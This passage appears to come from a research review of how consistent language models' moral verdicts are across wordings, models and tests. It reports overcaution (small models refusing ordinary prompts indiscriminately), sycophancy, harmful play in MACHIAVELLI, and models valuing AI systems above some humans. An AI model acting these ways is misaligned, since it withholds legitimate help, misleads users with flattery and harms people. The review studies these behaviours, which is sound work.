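The wording of the task can affect a model's verdict as much as the wording of the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left 100 stories unchanged and varied only how they asked for the verdict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, the part of the input where developers normally put instructions that apply throughout a conversation, changed 22.5%.

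The researchers conclude that the form of the task matters more than any change to the story, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable. They chose the 100 stories so that GPT-4.1's original answers were split equally among the four main verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts are by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a much larger share of borderline cases, which would raise the flip rate whatever the researchers changed.

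In another test, the models received each story with no instructions, as they might from a user. Another model then sorted the free-form replies into the usual verdicts, and 55% differed from the original ones. This sorting is imprecise. Two people who sorted 100 replies agreed on only 66% when they used all the categories, but on 89% when they only had to decide whether the reply blamed the narrator. Still, sorting errors can't easily explain the largest change. Across the wider sample of 1,200 original and rewritten stories, models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of verdicts when they had to give one, but in only 9.2% of free-form replies, where they tended to offer sympathy and practical advice instead. A test that forces a verdict may therefore be a poor guide to the advice people receive.

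A model may also express different values in short and long answers. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred models' values from short choices in everyday dilemmas, such as whether Emma should disclose her health status. Choosing disclosure counted in favour of honesty and courage, and choosing silence in favour of privacy. They then asked for long answers with 5, 10 or 20 arguments, the most important first, and inferred the model's values from the order. The two rankings of values were only weakly correlated in the five small open models they tested. Some of the mismatch may come from the different methods used to infer the values. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a questionnaire reveals the values behind a model's longer advice.

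### The contradiction rate of 78%

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) wrote four dilemmas and, for each, three prompts in the spirit of each of three ethical theories: deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules; utilitarianism, by their effects on well-being; and virtue ethics, by the character they express. They gave the 36 prompts to three fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They then translated the answers into logical formulas, with help from Gemini, and looked for contradictions between answers to the same dilemma under the same theory.

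The 78% comes from one dilemma under deontological prompts, where seven of the nine pairs of answers conflicted. In that dilemma, a dying woman with dementia asks every morning where her husband is, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store, although he died five years ago. In some other combinations of dilemma and theory, no pairs conflicted. Across all the paper's tables, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

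Even the 18% doesn't measure sensitivity to wording alone. One dementia prompt describes the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth and asks whether "this" is morally correct. Another describes telling the truth as rigid adherence to a rule and asks whether that is morally correct. The prompts favor different conclusions and ask about opposite acts. A model with a settled view should be able to answer both consistently, but this is a harder test than a paraphrase.

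The definition of a contradiction is also strict. In one example, Llama's two answers both treat the lie as a possibly justified act of compassion. In one answer, whether the lie is right depends on motives and consequences, and in the other it depends on weighing honesty against protecting the mother from harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a contradiction because the two formulas don't match, though most readers would probably see two vague statements of the same view.

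### Newer models and thinking mode

Many assistants now have a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This might make its moral verdicts steadier. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) compared instant answers with thinking mode in five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The 100 scenarios included trolley problems, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several, and current controversies such as autonomous weapons. Each model judged every scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts.

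Ten scenarios each came in two wordings. Every model, with or without thinking, gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs. That is much more consistent than the older studies would suggest, but ten pairs are so few that even a perfect score is compatible with a true consistency of about 70%.

Switching on thinking mode changed 1% of verdicts for Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. It more often changed the ethical theory the model named as its basis, in 9% to 19% of scenarios, so a model can give the same verdict but justify it differently.

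The models all agreed on 79 scenarios when they answered instantly. On the other 21, thinking seems to have increased agreement somewhat. The average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten, although Madur warns that this result wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In four of the 79, thinking led to disagreement.

Ten further scenarios each came in three versions that differed only in a person's nationality, race, religion or a similar trait. DeepSeek's verdict changed between versions in three scenarios without thinking and in one with thinking. For GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, the count fell from two to one, and for the other two models it stayed at one. These differences are small.

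The average amount of thinking ranged from 33 word fragments per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so the study can't show which model benefits most from thinking. Thinking also doesn't remove the sensitivity to instructions. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four somewhat older reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on their wider sample, changes to the instructions flipped 19.4% of verdicts.

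### Why the results differ

| Study | What changed | Cases | Models | Conflicting verdicts or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Surface details | 2,939 personal conflicts | Four from 2024–25 | 7.5% |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Point of view or forum language | The same | The same | 24.3% |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Order or place of instructions | 100 conflicts, many of them borderline | The same | About 23% |
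| Nokhiz and colleagues | The argument in the prompt, sometimes the act in question | Four dilemmas | Three small open models | 0–78% per dilemma and theory |
| Madur | Wording | Ten pairs | Five from 2025–26 | 0–10% |
| Madur | Thinking mode | 100 scenarios | The same | 1–9% |

The rates at which models change their answers mostly rise with the size of the change to the prompt. Adding a remark about the weather leaves the prompt almost unchanged, while retelling it in the third person alters nearly every sentence. A prompt that argues for the opposite conclusion gives the model a reason to change its answer.

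The number of possible verdicts also matters. Madur's models could only approve or disapprove, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva's had five options and therefore more ways to change. Among the flips caused by changes to the story, 58% reversed whether the narrator was to blame, which matters most to the person asking, and the rest only redistributed blame. If that proportion also holds for changes in point of view, those changes reversed about 14% of verdicts in this sense, which is much closer to Madur's results.

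Verdicts on ambiguous cases flip far more often than verdicts on clear ones. In the Reddit study, verdicts that blamed the other person flipped 8.9% of the time. The paper gives the rate for verdicts that nobody was at fault as 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another, but either figure makes them the least stable. When a model gave varying verdicts on the same story across 15 runs, changes to the story were also more likely to flip the verdict. A user who wants to know how much to trust a moral verdict could therefore ask again in a few new conversations.

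In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, and compared their answers to paraphrases, related questions and translations. Across related questions on the same topic, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, as on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. For GPT-4o the difference was only about 17%.

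The study by Moore and colleagues also compares models with people, which most of this research does not do. On a scale of inconsistency where 0 is perfect consistency and a complete reversal scores about 0.46, the human participants averaged 0.29 across related questions on a topic and Llama 3 averaged 0.19. Across paraphrases, the large models were at least as consistent as the participants. People also change their answers when a question about euthanasia shifts from morality to law, often with good reason. A flip rate above zero is therefore not by itself evidence that a model is worse than a human adviser.

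The newer models that Madur tested may have largely overcome the problem, but they also had an easier test, with two verdicts, simple paraphrases and many classic dilemmas that were almost certainly in their training data. Testing them on the Reddit stories would show how much of the improvement is real. Libert and colleagues found large effects of paraphrasing in tests that also included models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is a reason for caution.

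### Steadier without being wiser

Moore and colleagues regard consistency as necessary for good behaviour but not sufficient, because a model that never flips could still have the wrong values. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind have since shown experimentally that one kind of consistency can improve while other measures of moral judgment stay the same or get worse.

Researchers trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables*. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, compared them in pairs and received a reward for the ones it judged best. The researchers hoped that learning to argue well would teach it to judge well.

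When researchers reversed the order of the options in the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, the trained model changed its choice in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3% before training. Its share of indirect answers on ELEPHANT, a test of everyday advice, fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Judged by these figures alone, the training appears to have worked.

ELEPHANT also measures moral sycophancy by presenting a conflict from both sides and checking whether the model takes the side of whoever is speaking. This rate barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%. The rate at which the model accepted the user's framing of the problem rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. On MORABLES, which asks for the moral of a fable and has an answer key, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

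| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that change with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect answers | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct morals of fables | 56.5% | 53.4% |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues explain this by suggesting that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict needs premises for it, and that the easiest ones to use are those the user has supplied. They haven't tested this directly.

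Moral sycophancy is a kind of inconsistency. A model that tells a husband he was right about a quarrel, and then tells his wife that she was, has given incompatible verdicts on one event. So the result partly shows that consistency under one change doesn't carry over to another. The same training even made the model less consistent when it judged other people's arguments. Its preference changed with the order of presentation in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. The fables test more purely whether verdicts are right, although finding a fable's moral also requires reading comprehension.

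The experiment used three versions of one small model, each trained once. All three became more consistent under reordering, none became less sycophantic, and all did worse on the fables than the original model. This agreement among the versions makes the divergence more credible for this model, but it is little evidence about larger ones.

Sycophancy and sensitivity to order can fall together. When the researchers put four well-chosen examples in the original model's prompt, without further training, only 2.1% of its choices changed with the order and moral sycophancy fell to 26.8%. But the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases and declared 32 clear scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5. An evaluator who measured only sycophancy and sensitivity to order would have missed these problems.

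### Conduct in simulated situations

MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, records what a model does in fictional situations, whereas the tests described so far record what a model writes about a case. It consists of 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes in total. The model reads a scene, chooses from a list of actions and sees what happens next. In a typical scene, the player might be a courtier who finds a rival's love letters and can return them, burn them or use them for blackmail.

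The games award points for achievements such as gaining a title, and bad behaviour often helps players earn them. The researchers had GPT-4 label the scenes for deception, physical harm, theft, the pursuit of power and other categories. They then added up each player's harmful acts and compared the total with that of a player who chooses at random, because some games offer far more opportunities for harm than others.

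A program trained purely to earn points behaved worse than the random player. Language models behaved better, and better still when the prompt told them to act morally, but they usually earned fewer points as a result. A quiz on moral norms can't reveal this trade-off because it doesn't reward wrong answers. The tests used language models from 2023, so the scores themselves are out of date.

It is unclear how well behaviour in these games predicts behaviour elsewhere. A person who plays a ruthless courtier may be kind at work, and a model may likewise treat the story as fiction. Harm can also result from ignorance, but a player who opens a gate without realising that it will flood a village gets the same mark as one who wanted the flood. The honey example had the same problem, since a missing fact and a bad priority led to the same advice. Finally, chance affects what a model does, as it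 did in Libert and colleagues' insider-trading simulation, so a single playthrough may be unrepresentative and testers need to repeat such simulations many times.

### Testing for moral competence

A model can give acceptable answers for bad reasons, or just because it has read similar answers. The *Nature* paper *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), by Joshua May, Google DeepMind scientists and other academics, therefore distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance is producing appropriate answers, and competence is producing them based on the considerations that make them appropriate. The paper calls for tests that measure competence.

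The main obstacle to testing ethical reliability is that a model can imitate answers from its training data. Textbooks and forums often discuss the trolley problem, so a sensible answer to it is weak evidence of anything but memory. The researchers therefore recommend unusual cases that superficially resemble familiar ones but call for a different judgment. In one of their examples, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. This raises real questions, such as what it means for the child that its grandfather is also its biological father. Incest is not a relevant objection, although the case contains words that often occur with it, so a model that raises it is probably matching patterns.

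They also recommend varying the details of a case, as in the example of the surprise party and the day of the week, and checking whether the verdict changes when, and only when, it should. Most of the stability studies test only whether the verdict stays the same when it should. A model that answered "nobody was at fault" to every Reddit story would have had a flip rate of zero, but it would fail if the researchers added stories in which the narrator had hit someone.

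Moral disagreement makes such tests harder to score. The researchers accept that a question may have several appropriate answers and that the right one may depend on the cultural or professional setting. For example, people who agree that the day of the week on which someone lies is morally irrelevant may still disagree about whether it matters that the liar is the victim's doctor.

The proposal is a research plan and doesn't yet include a finished test with scores for many models. Its standard is also difficult to verify from answers alone. If a model responds correctly to every variation testers think of, that is good evidence that it tracks the relevant considerations, but another variation could still show that it relies on a shortcut.

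## Comparing many models: do the scores rise and fall together?

Giving many models the same tests shows whether those that do well on facts also do well on ethics. In the comparisons so far, models that scored higher on world knowledge also scored higher on knowledge of moral norms. Their behavior didn't improve in the same way, and on some tests it was worse. One small data set suggests that models that answer factual questions consistently also answer moral questions consistently, but its measure of consistency is questionable.

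Most of these comparisons use open models from 2022 to early 2025, which anyone can download and run. Today's leading models have far more knowledge and were trained differently, so the correlations may have changed.

### A capability score for 26 models

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues examined whether tests that developers advertise as measures of safety mostly measure general capability. The title is their term for passing off a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They gave 26 open chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU, medical exam questions and school mathematics, and combined each model's results into one capability score.

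They first rescaled each test so that the models' scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which stops a test with widely spread scores from dominating. They then calculated a weighted sum:

$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12}w_j z_{ij}$$

Here $c_i$ is the capability score of model $i$, $z_{ij}$ is its rescaled score on test $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the models' capability scores as widely as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, the capability score works much like an average of the test scores. It captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 tests and ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

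Finally, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test. This correlation uses only the order of the models, so it doesn't matter how far one model is ahead of another. The researchers scored every test so that a higher number meant better behaviour.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
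|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knows common moral judgments | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Rejects common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does little harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

ETHICS scores correlate with capability about as strongly as MMLU scores do (83.2%), even though MMLU is one of the 12 tests that make up the capability score. This fits the view that moral knowledge is a kind of factual knowledge. The correlation is weaker for some parts of ETHICS, ranging from 38.8% for questions about duties to 75.0% for questions about well-being.

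### Why conduct doesn't follow

The negative correlations in the table mean that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic and to do more harm in the games. The correlations look like stronger evidence than they are that capability makes conduct worse.

MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models, so the ranking depends on small differences. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of −50% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −74% to −14%. Still, the test gives some reason to doubt that greater capability leads to better conduct.

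Sycophancy has a stronger correlation, and it was almost the same (−65.6%) in base models, which have had no post-training. Part of this correlation may reflect better reading comprehension. Each test question follows a description of a person whose opinion on it is easy to guess. A very weak model may fail to infer that opinion and answer more or less at random, which makes it appear independent. Even if this explanation is right, users of a more capable model still get answers that match what they want to hear.

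Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability, while tests of propensity may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each new test, which is sensible because their ethics comparison includes only two tests of propensity. But some of their other results fit the pattern. SafetyBench, a multiple-choice exam about safety, has a correlation of 71.7% with capability. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) has correlations with capability ranging from −43% to −28%.

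The contrast also appears within BBQ, a test of social bias. A question might describe a pensioner and a teenager outside a shop and ask which of them can't use a phone. When the text includes the answer, the correlation between scores and capability is 76.8%. In the other version the text leaves it out, so the model should reply that it can't tell, and the correlation is −37.3%. More capable models were better at finding an answer but, if anything, slightly worse at refusing to guess from a stereotype. Models that guess an obscure date instead of admitting they don't know it have a similar fault.

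### What the capability correlations imply about facts and ethics

Ren and colleagues correlated each test with capability but didn't publish the correlations between TruthfulQA and the ethics tests. Their results still limit what those correlations can be. Suppose two tests have correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the same capability score. Their correlation with each other is then

$$r_{12}=r_1r_2+\rho\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

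The product $r_1r_2$ is the correlation the tests would have if capability were the only link between them. The other term covers whatever capability doesn't explain, such as a developer's decision to train against both false answers and flattery. In that term, $\rho$ is the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two scores. It is unknown but must lie between −1 and 1, which sets the lowest and highest possible values of $r_{12}$.

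For TruthfulQA and ETHICS, the product is $0.812\times0.822=0.67$ and the square root is 0.33. The correlation must therefore lie between 0.34 and 1.00. The same calculation gives the other ranges:

| Pair of tests | If capability is the only link | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA and ETHICS | 0.67 | 0.34 to 1.00 |
| TruthfulQA and resistance to sycophancy | −0.54 | −0.98 to −0.11 |
| TruthfulQA and MACHIAVELLI | −0.41 | −0.91 to 0.10 |
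| ETHICS and resistance to sycophancy | −0.55 | −0.97 to −0.13 |
| ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI | −0.41 | −0.90 to 0.08 |

So among these models, the ones that rejected misconceptions best must have tended to know more about moral norms and also to be more sycophantic. For MACHIAVELLI, even the direction is uncertain. (The direction is certain only if $r_1^2+r_2^2$ is greater than 1.)

Moral knowledge and resistance to sycophancy must also be negatively correlated, although both belong under ethical reliability. If they are averaged into one ethics score, its correlation with factual accuracy will therefore depend mainly on the weight given to each.

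These ranges assume that all the tests used the same models. Ren and colleagues describe their method that way, though they mention leaving out models that were missing from one unrelated test. The ranges also apply only to these 26 models, eight of which belong to one family, Qwen1.5. A different selection could give different correlations.

The choice of factual test matters as well. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version has a correlation of 81.2% with capability, but when models write their own answers and graders check only whether they are true, the correlation drops to 32.8%. The correlation between truthful answers and ETHICS could then be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.81, and that between truthful answers and resistance to sycophancy anywhere from −0.92 to 0.48, so it is no longer certain whether either is positive or negative. One likely reason for the weaker correlation with capability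 is that a model can score well on truthfulness by saying very little. When answers must be both true and informative, that correlation rises to 72.9%.

Calibration doesn't closely follow accuracy either. On MMLU, the correlation between accuracy and good calibration was 20.1%, using a measure closely related to expected calibration error. Factual reliability therefore divides in much the same way as ethical reliability. More capable models tend to know more answers, but whether a model holds back when it doesn't know is largely independent of its capability.

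These correlations don't show that learning facts improves moral knowledge or encourages flattery. ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores also have correlations of over 80% with the computing power used in training, so more computing power may simply improve both. For sycophancy, the correlation with computing power is −66.8%. Developers could break that pattern by training models specifically against flattery, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

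### Accuracy and honesty

The MASK benchmark allows a more direct comparison because it measures accuracy and honesty on the same statements. In its tests, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The models included several from OpenAI and Anthropic, so this gap isn't limited to open models.

By MASK's definition, however, a model with no stable belief can't lie, which may make weak models look better than they are. Poor comprehension may have the same effect in the sycophancy test.

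### Consistency in both domains

The evidence on consistency looks quite different. In *SaGE* (Semantic Graph Entropy), Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) measured how similar a model's answers are when a moral question is worded in five different ways. They had a language model, Vicuna-13B, paraphrase 10,000 moral questions from an existing collection, and gave the paraphrases to 11 models. Vicuna then summarised the principle behind each answer as a "rule of thumb", such as "you shouldn't lie to spare someone's feelings".

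Another program turned each answer or rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers used these to calculate a similarity $s_{ij}$ for every pair. The score is best understood as

$$\text{SaGE}=1-\bar d\,\frac{H}{\log n},\qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_i\sum_j s_{ij}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $\bar d$ is the average distance between them (one minus their similarity), and $p_i$ is answer $i$'s share of the total similarity. This formula is a reconstruction; the printed version has the average similarity in place of $\bar d$ and lacks a minus sign. The printed version would give scores above 1 for any answers that are even slightly similar, but all the published scores are below 0.7.

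On this reading, the entropy $H$ makes little difference, and SaGE mostly measures how similar the answers are on average. If four of five answers are identical and the fifth has nothing in common with them, $H/\log n$ is still 0.95, close to its maximum of 1. The average distance is 0.4, so the score is 0.62, almost the same as the average similarity of 0.60.

Two answers can be similar and still give opposite advice, as with "Yes, you should tell her, because honesty matters in a marriage" and "No, you shouldn't tell her, although honesty matters in a marriage". Bonagiri and colleagues used a similarity program trained to recognise contradictions, which should reduce this problem. They also had people judge whether pairs of answers to 500 questions were equivalent. SaGE correlated with these judgments at 0.56 for answers and 0.59 for rules. That is better than the older measures they tried,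 but it means that SaGE explains only about a third of the variation in human judgments.

### Is accuracy independent of consistency?

Bonagiri and colleagues also measured accuracy and consistency on TruthfulQA and on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short scene. They found no significant correlation between accuracy and consistency and concluded that the two are independent problems.

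Nine models are too few to support that conclusion. The correlation between accuracy and consistency, calculated from the published HellaSwag scores, is 0.62, which does not suggest independence, although the true value could still be zero. The correlation on TruthfulQA is 0.28 and is even less certain.

The paper doesn't give correlations between factual and moral scores, but it contains the figures needed to calculate them:

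| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA consistency | Moral consistency (answers) | Moral consistency (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.357 | 0.258 | 0.243 | 0.252 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.260 | 0.258 | 0.263 | 0.268 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.374 | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.284 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.351 | 0.285 | 0.282 | 0.290 |
| OPT-13B | 0.341 | 0.315 | 0.312 | 0.318 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.567 | 0.421 | 0.405 | 0.407 |
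| Falcon-7B | 0.343 | 0.577 | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.388 | 0.452 | 0.362 | 0.452 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.374 | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.575 |

TruthfulQA accuracy correlates only weakly with moral consistency (about 0.2), whether consistency is measured in the answers or in the rules. TruthfulQA consistency correlates at 0.97 with moral consistency in the answers and above 0.99 in the rules. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a model's consistency on factual questions predicts its moral consistency almost perfectly, while its accuracy is a poor predictor.

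The low correlation is weak evidence because, with only nine models, the true value could be as low as −0.5 or as high as 0.8. The correlation also depends on the test. HellaSwag accuracy has a correlation of 0.70 with moral consistency in the answers and 0.75 with moral consistency in the rules.

Five of the nine models are different sizes of OPT, which Meta released in 2022 without training it as a chat assistant, and all five have low consistency in both domains. This contrast between the OPT models and the other four can produce a high overall correlation by itself. It isn't the whole explanation, because the correlation with the rules column is also above 0.95 within each group, but correlations from only four or five models are fragile.

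The closeness of the scores is more suspicious. TruthfulQA consistency and moral consistency in the rules never differ by more than 0.016 for any model. There is no obvious reason why being consistent about cracking one's knuckles should be exactly as hard as being consistent about lying to a friend. More likely, SaGE captures something about how a model writes, such as how long its answers are or how often it repeats stock phrases.

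The results for the other two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, add to this doubt. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the highest moral consistency of all the models when SaGE compares answers (0.681), but it scores well below Falcon-7B when SaGE compares rules (0.478 against 0.563). GPT-4's rules score only 0.438. Falcon-7B was a small and fairly weak model even in 2023, and it would be surprising if it had much steadier moral principles than GPT-4. (The GPT scores come from a tenth of the questions, though that is still about a thousand.)

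But writing style can't be a fixed trait that determines every score, because Falcon-7B's consistency falls from 0.577 on TruthfulQA to 0.289 on HellaSwag. Across the nine models, HellaSwag consistency has a correlation of 0.73 with moral consistency in the rules, well below the near-perfect correlation for TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA and the moral questions both require a short reply to a direct question, while HellaSwag requires continuing a scene. This shared format may explain some of the close match between TruthfulQA and moral consistency.

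Researchers could avoid much of the problem by recording whether the verdict changes rather than how alike the answers sound. SaGE's results are compatible with some models being generally steadier than others, but they don't establish it.

### Coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' values were consistent by repeatedly asking them which of two states of the world they preferred. A model that prefers A to B and B to C, for example, should also prefer A to C. Models with higher MMLU scores had more consistent preferences, which suggests that factual accuracy and consistent values can go together.

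This method doesn't depend on how similar the answers sound, which is an advantage over SaGE. But it forces a choice even if the model would call two outcomes equally good or refuse to compare them. Weak models may also choose haphazardly or be swayed by the order of the options. Their preferences would then look incoherent because they don't handle the questions well, which is much the same reason their factual answers are poor.

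Coherence doesn't make preferences acceptable either. Mazeika and colleagues reported that some models valued AI systems above some humans.

### Facts, harmful requests and the choice of models

*OpenEthics* (Çetin, Özen and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It used 135 factual prompts, including common misconceptions and questions about things that don't exist. Another 174 prompts tested safety, for example by asking how to steal someone's identity, and 149 tested fairness, which covered stereotypes, hate speech and harassment. Each model received every prompt in English and Turkish. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer was acceptable.

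In English, the average score was 94.3% for safety and 96.8% for fairness, but only 49.5% for the factual prompts. These averages don't show that the models were better at ethics than at facts, since the factual questions may just have been harder. The correlations across models are more informative. Çetin and colleagues don't report them, but their published scores give the following:

| Correlation with the factual score | English | Turkish |
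|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Fairness | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The English correlation for safety is close to zero, and most of it comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which did poorly on both measures. Without that model, the correlation is 0.05. It is low partly because 21 of the 29 models scored above 95% for safety, which leaves little variation in the safety scores.

Refusing a request also takes little knowledge. Models refused 69% of the safety prompts in English but only 2% of the factual ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the smallest, scored 34.9% on facts and 98.9% on safety. It refused about 90% of the safety prompts and 46% of the fairness prompts, so its high safety score may partly reflect indiscriminate refusal. Llama 3.1 70B scored much higher on facts (61.1%) but lower on safety (89.3%).

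Factual scores also differed with model size much more than safety scores did. Among models not trained to write out their reasoning, those with more than 10 billion parameters averaged 55.7% on facts, compared with 43.7% for smaller ones. On safety, the larger models averaged 96.9% and the smaller ones 96.3%.

Fairness may have a higher correlation because it is harder for models to score well on it by refusing. They refused only 18% of the fairness prompts, and to answer the others well they had to recognise a stereotype and respond to it sensibly.

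Some of the models were barely usable in Turkish. Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.3% on facts and 44.1% on safety, while Gemma-2-27B scored 56.0% and 97.5%. A model with a poor command of Turkish will do badly on any test in Turkish, so language skill raises or lowers both scores. Excluding the six models with the lowest overall scores reduces the correlation between facts and safety from 0.86 to 0.58.

The correlation for the same models can therefore be 0.18 or 0.86, depending on the language of the test. The more the models differ in basic competence, the more their factual and ethical scores are likely to move together. Choosing between two leading assistants that are both fluent and well trained to refuse dangerous requests is closer to the English case, where the factual score barely predicted safety.

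Jailbreaks can change the correlation too. When Çetin and colleagues added jailbreak instructions to some of the safety prompts, the English correlation between safety and the ordinary factual score rose to 0.45. Some weak models that had scored well on safety became less safe, with Qwen2.5-1.5B's score falling from 98.9% to 80.6%. *Safetywashing* found the opposite pattern, with more capable models less resistant to jailbreaks. The two studies used different models and attacks, and the 0.45 is based on 12 harmful requests combined with 36 jailbreak templates, so the direction of the relationship under attack is still unclear.

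Using Gemini as the judge is another source of uncertainty. If it gives higher scores to a certain style, a model that writes in that style may score higher on both factual and ethical reliability without being better at either. Çetin and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini may favour Google's own Gemma models, which ranked near the top.

Their scores also allow a comparison that largely removes differences in size. DeepSeek made three of the models by training Llama or Qwen models on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. Each has a counterpart of the same size from the same family:

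| Model family and size | Factual score: standard version | Factual score: DeepSeek version | Safety: standard version | Safety: DeepSeek version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 63.1% | 54.8% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 59.1% | 47.7% | 97.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 58.6% | 39.5% | 97.1% | 69.0% |

In every pair, the DeepSeek version did worse on both facts and safety than its same-size counterpart, and the pair with the largest factual gap also had the largest safety gap. Training on R1's reasoning may have weakened both, but the test conditions could also be responsible. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have cut off models that write out their reasoning first. The Qwen pairs also differ in more than this training, because DeepSeek started from Qwen's base models rather than the finished assistants.

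## Putting the same pressure on factual and moral answers

Factual and moral tests usually differ in format and difficulty as well as in subject, so some researchers put the same pressure on factual and moral answers and count how often a model changes its answer. In the largest of these experiments, models accepted corrections more readily than mistakes on factual questions, but accepted both about equally often on moral ones. That contrast probably comes from a fault in the moral half of the experiment, where the models' first answers matched the answer key no more often than chance would predict. Other studies suggest that how firmly a model keeps to its answer depends mainly on whether it can settle the question, and less on whether the question is about facts or values.

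### Notes from experts and majorities

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) took 1,000 factual items from TruthfulQA and MMLU and 2,000 moral items from ETHICS. They turned every item into a choice between options A and B, with the correct answer in each position half the time. Nine models, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, first answered without pressure.

The researchers then put a note before each question, claiming either that experts endorsed an option or that most respondents had chosen it. The notes came in three strengths, pointed either towards or away from the answer in the key, and gave no reason for the answer. With three versions of the general instructions, this made 36 conditions per item and 972,000 responses in total.

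Two rates summarise the results:

- Harmful compliance is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons when the note supports the wrong option.
- Beneficial compliance is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when the note supports the right option.

The ratio $A$ is beneficial compliance divided by harmful compliance. On factual questions, GPT-4o corrected 20.9% of its wrong answers and abandoned 6.4% of its right ones, so its $A$ was 3.26. Kim and Flanigan call a model with an $A$ of 1 direction-blind, because it follows the note equally often whether doing so improves its answer or makes it worse.

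These are the results for the strongest notes, in percent:

| Model | Facts: accuracy | Facts: harmful | Facts: beneficial | Morals: accuracy | Morals: harmful | Morals: beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 6.4 | 20.9 | 48.6 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 33.4 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 68.2 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.6 | 8.3 | 20.8 | 49.4 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2 | 47.1 | 60.6 | 50.3 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
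| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 52.1 | 67.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.0 | 67.9 | 71.1 | 53.4 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-24B | 74.3 | 25.1 | 54.5 | 49.8 | 45.6 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.2 | 29.3 | 21.7 | 50.1 | 43.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.8 | 26.6 | 22.3 | 49.7 | 36.0 | 39.7 |

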